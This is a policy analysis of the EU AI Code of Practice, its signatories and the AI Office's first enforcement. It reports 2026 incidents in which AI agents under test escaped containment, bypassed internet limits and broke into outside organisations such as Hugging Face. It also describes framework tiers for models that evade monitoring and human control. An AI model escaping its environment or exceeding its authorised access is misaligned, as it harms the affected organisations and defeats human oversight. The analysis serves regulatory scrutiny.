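xAI appears separately, for the safety and security chapter alone. The European Commission had listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. Eight small firms have left since then and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined. These changes hardly affect the safety chapter, which applies only to companies whose models pose systemic risk. Most of the 21 probably have no such model.

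Whether a company has signed the Code is a poor guide to whether it has published a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies as of late 2025. Six of them have signed the whole Code, xAI has signed part of it, and five have not signed. Mistral has signed the whole Code but is not among the twelve.

| Developer | Position on the Code | Safety policy on METR's list |
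|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters | Yes |
| Mistral | Signed all three chapters | No |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | Yes |
| G42, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA | Not on the list of signatories | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not on the list of signatories | No |

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, eight days after the Commission published the final text. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*). His two main reasons were that the Code went beyond the Act and that it created legal uncertainty for developers. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* also reports the second reason.

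The first complaint has some basis, since lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the Act makes external evaluation compulsory. The second is a weaker reason to refuse the Code, because although the Code leaves terms such as "acceptable" risk open, a company that rejects it must interpret Article 55 with even less guidance.

Meta may have had a further reason not to sign the Code, because it had built its position in AI on the Llama models, which anyone can download. If a signatory finds after release that a model's risks are unacceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can do this quickly when the model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

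Meta refused to sign the Code but has its own safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 1.1 of the framework to 14 July 2025, four days before the refusal. Meta also says it will work with the AI Office on the Act's separate transparency rules, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

### xAI's signature of one chapter

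xAI said on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) records. It called the rest of the Code "overreach", according to TechInformed, and objected particularly to the copyright provisions. The Commission says that xAI must therefore show "via alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

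xAI thus accepted the chapter that contains the measure industry had fought hardest, compulsory external evaluation, and declined the two that cover documentation and copyright. Its choice also makes Meta's position clearer. Meta could have signed the other two chapters and refused only the safety chapter, but it refused all three.

xAI's own policy did not immediately come to resemble the chapter it had signed. Three weeks after the announcement, xAI (2025) published the final version of its Risk Management Framework. This was the document that dropped the specific capability thresholds in xAI's earlier draft. It organises risk under malicious use and loss of control, and describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Code requires measurable tiers for four named risks, and a signatory has no option to leave them unused.

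xAI could have met the Code's requirements in a confidential document for the AI Office. The August framework therefore does not prove a breach, but it does show that signing the Code did not stop xAI from weakening what it told the public.

### The Chinese developers

No Chinese developer was on the first list or the list of September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) included DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in its November 2025 comparison of the Code with company policies, but it had no safety framework to cite for any of them.

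Some Chinese companies have been willing to sign international pledges. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the three had published the framework it promised when SaferAI checked in 2025.

The safety chapter may also not have applied to some well-known Chinese models. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, a design that saves a great deal of computation. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

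6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Unless the Commission designated V3 individually, DeepSeek would have only the basic duties for it. Because V3 is free to download, DeepSeek could probably claim the exemptions for open models, including the exemption from appointing a representative in Europe. It would still need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but would have until August 2027 to produce them because V3 was on the market before the duties began.

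Newer Chinese models may well be over the threshold, but the Commission would normally learn this from the developer, which has to notify it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. That capacity would be useful for checking any developer, especially one with no office in Europe and no public safety policy.

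### What refusing changes

A company that refuses the Code keeps all the duties of Article 55 but loses an agreed way of showing that it meets them.

The European Commission says in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that it will focus enforcement for signatories on monitoring whether they follow the Code. Officials can ask for the document that corresponds to each commitment. A company that hasn't signed has to supply its own list of commitments and persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

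If Meta released a model above the compute threshold, it could submit its Frontier AI Framework, its test results, a description of its security and its procedure for incidents, and argue that these satisfy Article 55. It would not be bound by the Code's deadlines, so it could try to justify reporting a security breach after eight days instead of five. It could also defend its internal tests without first searching for external evaluators. But the AI Office could compare Meta's evidence with the Model Reports from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and ask why Meta had omitted something its competitors considered necessary.

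Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that signed the Code were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The law firm UGGC Avocats reported that the Commission had already announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign.

By early December 2026 there was little public sign of this difference in treatment. The Commission's publicly known requests for information about safety incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so signing the Code did not protect them from scrutiny. The AI Office may have questioned Meta privately. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

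American politics also makes refusing the Code less risky than the rules alone suggest. Bertuzzi reported in August 2025 that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. After Brussels fined Google 890 million euros under a different law in July 2026, Trump said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay for it, Soares reports. A case against Meta, the best-known refuser, would probably bring a similar response. Researchers and campaign groups had anticipated such pressure and wrote to the Commission that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate.

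### Whether the Code changed the companies' policies

All twelve companies on METR's list had published a framework, or at least a draft, by March 2025, four months before the final Code, so the Code cannot be the reason any of these policies exists. Some companies may have been preparing for the Act or following the Code's drafts, but the Seoul deadline of February 2025 explains the timing better.

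Many of the practices in the policies also predate the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, July 2025) matches the Code's safety and security measures with what companies were already doing. Any later claim that the Code caused a practice needs a baseline like this.

Mistral should be the clearest test. It signed the Seoul commitments, had published no framework by the time of SaferAI's study, and then signed the Code. If it has a model that poses systemic risk, it must now write a framework and send it to the AI Office. A company that ignored a voluntary promise would then have written the framework because EU law backed the requirement. But the Code does not always require a public summary, so the framework could exist without anyone outside Mistral and the AI Office having seen it. Mistral is also French, so even if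 the Code has transformed its practices, that would be evidence that EU law works in Europe rather than an example of the Brussels effect.

xAI offers weak evidence of influence abroad. On 31 December 2025 xAI (2025) issued a new version of its policy under the title Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. California's law uses almost the same name for the document it requires, and it took effect the next day, so the change of title probably owes more to Sacramento than to Brussels. The version of June 2026 does refer to the EU. In a footnote, xAI (2026) attributes some of its terminology to the Code's safety chapter and links to the Code. However, both versions sort model behaviour into the same three groups (openness to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and capabilities with both civil and harmful uses) in the same words. The Code has clearly reached xAI's vocabulary. It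 is less clear that it has reached xAI's methods.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is stronger evidence. It restores manipulation as a risk category and sets out three tiers for loss of control, which the Code requires signatories to assess. At the second tier, a model can reliably avoid detection across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework tracked AI self-improvement but had no such tiers for evasion. OpenAI calls the new tiers exploratory, except for the part on self-improvement. California's law also covers models that evade their developers' control, so these changes can't be credited to the EU alone.

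OpenAI has given two accounts of how much the Code changed. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, says OpenAI has strengthened its approach to safety and security "in line with the EU framework". Most of its examples are things OpenAI had done "for years", such as testing models before release, publishing the results and bringing in outside testers. When OpenAI announced the new framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation and the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The second account fits the documents better. The Code made OpenAI extend and reorganise an existing system and explain it to a regulator.

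The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined nearly 3,000 companies worldwide and found that almost half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The largest group of these is in the United States. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, presents this as growing evidence that it is too soon to write off the EU's influence.

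The opinion article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes nearly half of the companies that cite the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it. The location of a company's headquarters doesn't establish this, because the Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and an American company may cite it because it has to obey it there. The figures also concern the whole Act and companies that mostly use AI, so they are weak evidence about the few that develop frontier models. And a company can cite a law without changing its behaviour, as Hajdari concedes.

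### Changes for all users or only for Europeans

OpenAI's new framework mixes worldwide and European rules. Its risk categories, its tiers and its rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk apply to every covered model, so Americans benefit from them too. OpenAI also uses one document per model as both the Model Report under the Code and the "transparency report" that California requires. Writing one report is less work than writing two, which is the reasoning behind the de facto Brussels effect. But the EU and California are asking for similar things here, so OpenAI might have written much the same report for California alone.

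The rules on supervision split more clearly by region. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, while an American company in the group is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI promises to update a Model Report when its reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, but only for models subject to the EU Act. If OpenAI stopped offering a model in Europe, the promise would no longer cover it, even if American customers were still using it. OpenAI also promises to consider an update every six months for its most capable frontier models, and doesn't repeat the EU Act limit for that promise.

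The theory of the Brussels effect predicts roughly this division, since a company can split paperwork by region far more cheaply than it can split testing.

### Models that reach Europe late or not at all

A company can also comply with EU rules by delaying a model's release in Europe or by never releasing it there. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expected that some of the most advanced models might arrive in Europe a few weeks late while companies completed their compliance work. The Act's duties still apply in full when a delayed model arrives, but the company is treating Europe as a separate market. If it finishes a safety test for the EU three weeks after the American launch, Americans will have been using the model during those weeks while Europeans could not.

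AI companies were already delaying or limiting releases in Europe before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU, Britain or Switzerland, where it arrived the following February. The Act is very unlikely to have been the main cause, because those rules were not yet in force and the Act does not apply in Britain or Switzerland.

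Some developers have used licences to restrict the use of their models in Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, gives no rights over its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans may use products that others build with them. Meta announced a similar restriction in July 2024, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Its main concern then was the GDPR and the use of Europeans' data for training. Tencent, a Chinese company, excludes the whole EU from its licences for several Hunyuan models.

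Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company still builds the model into a product for sale there, that company counts as the model's provider. This closes a gap, but it places the duties on a business that did not train the model and may know little about how it was made. A licence also does not stop anyone from downloading the model files.

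The restrictions on Anthropic's most capable models in 2026 had causes other than EU rules. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its cyberattack capabilities, and it delayed the general release of Mythos-class models worldwide. In June 2026, a US directive restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Bertuzzi reports that a model based on Mythos was "pulled under US export control restrictions" over its cyber capabilities. The US government then determined whether Europeans could use the model, and no change to the Code could have altered that.

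Both events nonetheless show how much the Act's reach depends on whether a model is offered in Europe. Its duties and the Commission's new powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* describes them as covering "any provider that makes a general-purpose AI model available within the EU". A limited release may be enough, because supplying a model to one European bank as part of a business would probably count. But if nobody in the EU receives the model, the developer generally doesn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report on it, unless it uses the model internally in a way the rules cover.

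The EU also loses bargaining power when a model is withheld from Europe. The Commission's strongest measure is to order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. That threat has no force against a company that has already decided to do without European customers, or whose own government forbids it to serve them.

Europeans would still be exposed to some of the risks from a model sold only in the United States. A criminal with access to it could use it to attack a hospital in Lyon, and the AI Office might have received no test results, no description of the safeguards and no notice that the model existed.

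## The agent incidents of summer 2026 and the AI Office's first inquiries

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. An agent is a model set up to carry out computer tasks by itself, such as running programs or visiting websites. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The EU gained the power to enforce its frontier-model rules days later, on 2 August, and these events became the AI Office's first major cases. The cases are awkward because the AI Act mainly covers products that companies sell, and the harm came from the companies' own experiments.

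Other developers had similar accidents. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also mentioned Meta and independent testing organisations when discussing such incidents on 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists European, Australian and American websites among the targets.

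### The companies' steps and the EU's

| 2026 | Companies | EU |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI models escape a test; OpenAI files no incident report | |
| Late July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the July incidents | The Commission is in contact with both companies |
| 2 August | | Enforcement powers begin |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a partial pause in training | |
| 24 August | | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
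| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish reports on the Hugging Face attack | |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces pauses in some testing and training | |
| September | Google discloses its incident; OpenAI announces a wider pause | Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposes talks with developers about the pace of AI |
| October | | The AI Office reviews replies and questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
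| November | OpenAI describes new safety reviews; Anthropic postpones a training run | The Commission confirms what it has asked the two companies |

The EU's formal powers did not prompt the companies' first steps. OpenAI announced its partial pause in training six days before the first requests went out. Fortune noted at the time that OpenAI published a report on the attack on 26 August, alongside reports by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) described a halt to its external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

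OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company said it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reports differ on the reason. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the pause to an agent that got past limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to incidents over the summer involving American government websites.

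These pauses stopped work inside the companies, wherever it took place. The Commission could not easily have ordered that, because its strongest measures concern a model's availability in Europe. But the companies decided what to pause and for how long, and which accidents to make public.

Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them about the July incidents before going public, and that the Commission would see whether to "follow up more formally", according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The European Parliament seems to have had no such warning. Brando Benifei, its lead negotiator on the Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports.

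The private briefings are better evidence of EU influence than the pauses. Two American companies told a foreign regulator about embarrassing accidents before they told their customers, and both had signed a code that requires them to report incidents to that regulator. The Commission could not yet fine them, but its power to do so was due to begin within days, and the companies may have wanted to start on good terms.

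### The first requests for information

The AI Office talked to developers for a year before it used its new powers. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the AI Office's approach up to August as very cooperative.

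In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' analyses, gives 29 August, but an interview of 26 August already mentioned the requests. The first requests therefore can't have gone out on 29 August, though a further batch may have.

There were two sets of questions. One dealt with safety and security, and Virkkunen said it went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. It covered three subjects:

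- **Security.** How does the company protect its models, and do they run in environments they cannot break out of?
- **External evaluation.** How does the company let independent experts test its models?
- **Monitoring of use.** How does the company keep track of what happens with a model once it is on the market?

The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the summary of training content the Act requires nor joined the informal dialogues. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, instead says the safety questions went to more than 30 companies and the copyright questions came later. Mondaq's version is more plausible because the experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the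 systemic-risk duties, while every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a training summary.

Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that the recipients included Chinese companies. No Chinese developer has signed the Code, but the AI Office can use a formal request to question a company that has not volunteered to explain itself. The Office would still have to obtain an answer from a company that might have no staff in Europe.

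#### Simple requests and requests by decision

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The term has a specific legal meaning in the EU. In other fields, such as competition, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. A company must answer a request by decision, and the Commission can also punish it for refusing.

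This distinction applies less clearly to frontier models than the title suggests. Mondaq describes it only for requests about AI systems, the finished products built on models. For the models themselves, Article 91 of the Act provides for a request that states its legal basis and purpose, sets a deadline and warns of fines. Article 101 lists failure to comply with such a request as a ground for a fine, with no exception for simple requests.

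If a company ignored one of the August letters, the wording of Article 101 might already give the Commission grounds to fine it. But as simple requests are usually understood, the Commission would first have to issue a decision ordering the company to reply. A cautious regulator would issue the decision first, since a court would be more likely to uphold a fine for defying an explicit order. This takes longer, which may be why a lawyer for providers warns that the request was "not as simple as the title may suggest".

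#### The questions about the incidents

Until October, the Commission had not publicly linked a formal request to the break-ins. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

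The Commission later confirmed the substance. In European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, it says that it asked both companies about:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment;
- whether any of these affected the EU;
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

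The first question covers much more than the accidents already in the news. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to tell the public, but in answering this question they have to account for every escape, and misleading answers can lead to fines. Anthropic found its three cases only after it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. That is about one case in 47,000 runs. A company that had never done such a review might honestly believe it had nothing to report.

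Google and other large developers also received requests about their safety arrangements, as Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?* reports. In the article, Virkkunen accuses companies of spending too little time and money on testing their models.

The Commission can request information without alleging a breach, and a request need not lead to a formal case. Hardwareluxx points out that in October the Commission had neither established a breach nor imposed a penalty. The form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was also unknown then. In its November account, the Commission still describes only questions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the rules are working because companies have already had to supply information, but he would not give details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the AI Office has learned anything new from the answers.

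### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Most of the inquiry's legal difficulty comes from Article 2(8), which exempts from the Act any research, testing or development of AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

#### The case for the exemption

The plain wording favours the companies. A test of an unreleased model in a closed environment is testing before release, even if it goes badly wrong. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also supports them, since it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, Article 55 does not cover purely experimental models.

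The structure of the law also gives some support. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" organised around concepts such as placing on the market. The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model implies that the model is already on the market. Gori said experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model's release.

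The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it appears to. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law. Trying out recruitment software on real job applicants would be an example. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a closed environment, and nobody planned to test them on Hugging Face.

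The Commission could answer that the exception exists to protect people outside the laboratory, who face the same danger from an accidental trial as from a planned one. This is a sensible reading of the exception's purpose, but it stretches the definition, and companies facing large fines will insist that the Commission follow the definition as written.

#### The case against it

The Commission relies on the duties themselves, which it told Soares apply across the whole life of a model, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Providers can also be required to notify the Commission before training ends. Neither provision would make much sense if the Act did not cover anything that happened before release.

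The two sides' arguments can be reconciled, at least for some models. A company that eventually sells a model in Europe must have dealt with the risks of developing it along the way, but if the company never sells it there, the exemption covers the whole project. This is hard to apply during a test, when nobody may know yet whether the company will release the model.

The Commission has given slightly different accounts of when the rules apply. Regnier told AFP that the law can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" against a provider that suffers a loss of control affecting the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). According to Punto Informatico, another official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened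 with Hugging Face.

The AI Office can ask whether a test environment is secure before anything goes wrong if the duties cover the entire life cycle, but has to wait for an accident if the Act applies only after an escape. Neither Article 2(8) nor its exception mentions effects on the EU market, so the Commission would have to base a condition about such effects on another provision, perhaps the definition of systemic risk.

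Some people who want the strictest rules agree with the companies' reading. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, argue that the current rules "do not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans unprotected. The Commission rejects the claim, but a company could quote Benifei in its defence if the dispute reached court. The four members want new legislation, particularly the rules on liability for AI harms that the EU shelved.

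#### GPT-5.6 Sol

The Article 2(8) exemption may help OpenAI less than it would help Anthropic or a developer with only unreleased models. One of the two OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public days earlier, so testing Sol in July was no longer testing before release. If OpenAI offered Sol in the EU from the start, Article 2(8) by its own terms does not cover that testing.

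OpenAI could reply that the tested version was different from the one customers used. Testers commonly remove a model's safeguards, and a company might call the result a separate research model. OpenAI could also argue that the unreleased model working with Sol was responsible. The first reply is weak because it would let a company escape the rules by switching off a product's safeguards, exactly when the model is most dangerous. The second would depend on technical evidence about what each model did.

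*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest of the faulty tests to April. Anthropic's legal position may differ for each model, depending on whether that model was already on the EU market on the day it got out of its test environment.

| Model that breaks out of a test | Strength of the case for applying the Act |
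|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Strong. The exemption covers only work before release |
| Unreleased, but later sold in the EU | Moderate. The company must address risks from development, though it can dispute when that duty begins |
| Never offered in the EU | Weak. The Commission has to rely on the effects of the escape |

The Commission could therefore build its first case on Sol and leave the harder cases for later. That case would establish that the Act covers tests on models already on sale, without settling whether the EU can regulate a San Francisco lab that has nothing on the European market yet.

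#### What a remedy would look like

Even if the Act applies, its strongest remedies do not fit accidents in testing very well. Withdrawing Sol from European customers, for example, would not have made OpenAI's next test safer. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or have shut down the model and moved on to another.

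Pandit suggested that regulators spell out the safeguards they might demand, such as cutting models off from the internet until a safety problem is solved. The Commission could ask for a measure like this under its power to require providers to reduce a serious risk. OpenAI said in November that it trains frontier models without live internet access, so it had adopted a version of this measure without an order. The main difference under an order would be that OpenAI could not later drop the measure on its own.

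Other laws might fill part of the gap. Pandit mentions EU rules on cybersecurity and data protection, which apply whether or not a company has released its model. Gori points to the EU's Product Liability Directive for compensation. A manufacturer can argue under the directive that a product left its control against its will, and courts would have to decide whether that defence is good enough for a developer whose agent escaped.

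### Were the break-ins serious incidents?

Whether a company had to report the break-ins depends on a different definition. Under the Act, an event is a serious incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. Going through the list for the Hugging Face attack:

- **Death or serious harm to health.** Nothing in the published accounts suggests any.
- **Critical infrastructure.** Many AI developers depend on Hugging Face, but the disruption would have to be both serious and irreversible.
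- **Property or the environment.** The cost of investigating and repairing the systems might count as harm to property. Whether it was serious is open to argument.
- **Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights.** This would be the most promising category if the agents had reached personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Hugging Face found that other customer-facing models and datasets were unaffected, according to Hardwareluxx, which weakens the argument without excluding it.

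So the attack may not have been a serious incident under the Act, though it alarmed governments more than any other event. It mattered because of what the agents could do and might have done to a hospital or a bank, but the Act's definition covers only harm that occurred.

The Code is easier to apply, because agents that break into another company's working systems have plainly caused a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory has five days to send its first report on one. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) gives 20 July as the date OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, so the first report would have been due by 25 July. Commission officials said that OpenAI had "informed" them, but did not say that it had filed a report in the form the Code sets out.

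The same reporting deadline applied to Anthropic, counted from when its review found each case, even if the break-in was months old. The rule is fair to a company that finds an old accident late, but it also means that a company with poor monitoring has less to report than one that checks its records thoroughly, unless the AI Office asks about containment breaches directly, as it has now done.

In an earlier accident, in May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service from which programmers download software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. If Soares describes the Commission's position accurately, it already treats at least some testing accidents as reportable, and OpenAI, one of the Code's best-known signatories, failed to meet the requirement.

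Neither the July briefings nor the new powers would have brought the May accident to light by themselves, because someone had to learn of it first. The AI Office now has a secure channel for people working with AI companies to report violations, as the Code's drafters had asked. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. Being attacked by an agent would not by itself qualify a company to use that second channel.

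The Commission also faces a timing problem, because the RubyGems accident, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three cases all took place before 2 August, when it gained the power to fine companies. The duties already applied, but a company could argue that a fine would punish it retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as a report that was still missing or a risk assessment that ignored what had happened. It could also fine a company for giving misleading answers to the October questions, whatever a court decided about the earlier incidents.

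### Staff, experts and access to models

An inquiry into how several companies contain their most advanced models needs people who understand such systems. The counts of how many the AI Office has vary:

| Source | Staff on AI safety or enforcement | Whole AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| A report on Virkkunen's answer to Parliament, June 2026 | 40 on AI safety | 140 |
| The Next Web, late July | 36 in the unit that evaluates advanced models | |
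| A Commission official, late July | 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance | 145 |
| AFP, autumn | | About 125 |

The first figures come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and the official's figures come from Soares. The three counts for the safety team are close enough that they could describe the same group at different times. The fall in the total from 145 to 125 is harder to explain, but the sources may count different categories of staff.

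Either number is small for the task. Researchers had counted about 33 models above the compute threshold by mid-2025, which would give the safety team little more than one person per model, and the number of models has been growing. The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts for the AI Office, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety team, it would double in size.

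On 18 May, before the break-ins, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups, including Benifei and the German conservative Axel Voss, wrote to the Commission about staffing at the AI Office. According to The Next Web, they warned that the office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks".

Virkkunen responded to the same concern in a written answer to a Parliament question. She said that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a cybersecurity unit in the Commission were helping, and that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory from August, according to Agence Europe. Her answer doesn't deal with the complaint that the Office has too few people to read what companies send or to run tests once it has access.

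Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that ENISA needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, whose distribution abroad the US government had restricted. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access, meaning agreed terms on which European testers can examine advanced models. Such terms might prevent long negotiations with a company, but they cannot override a US export restriction.

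#### The Scientific Panel

The AI Office can draw on the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026. Its members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. They advise on how to evaluate models and can alert the Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung among the members, all three of whom helped write the Code's safety chapter.

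The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then supplied questions for the inquiry's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside experts are useful in this role because they may know which details a developer would prefer to leave vague, but they don't replace permanent staff. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still working out the scope of its first projects on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

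The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, supports its work on testing and evaluating models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Several critics doubt the Commission's will to enforce the rules more than its legal powers. Benifei has called for the AI Office to have political backing and operational independence as well as staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued that an office with only about 35 people on enforcement should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that its first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". By that measure the Office started reasonably well, sending its first questions to the right companies within three weeks of gaining its powers. But more than three months later, it had made no public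 finding on even the simplest question, whether OpenAI was required to report the May accident or face a penalty.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules, amended the Act a week before the enforcement powers began. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but kept the systemic-risk duties in Article 55 and the August 2026 start of their enforcement.

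The Omnibus's main change for the AI Office is to make it solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The original Act already let the Office supervise the first group. National authorities remain responsible for other AI systems. The Office can therefore examine both an OpenAI model and the ChatGPT service that runs on it, whereas OpenAI might otherwise have had to deal with regulators in several countries.

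The new arrangement gives the AI Office stronger investigative tools for supervising AI systems. Under Article 75a, the Office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people for information, according to Mondaq. But when it investigates a model under Article 55, it still relies on requests for information and evaluations of the model.

The July incidents do not fit neatly under either the rules for models or the rules for AI systems. An agent combines a model with software that lets it use tools, and that combination looks like an AI system. If the AI Office could treat OpenAI's test agents as a system under its supervision, it might be able to interview the staff who ran the test. But OpenAI had not put them on the market or into service, so Article 2(8) would again be an obstacle. Inspecting premises would also be of limited use if the servers, logs and engineers were all in California.

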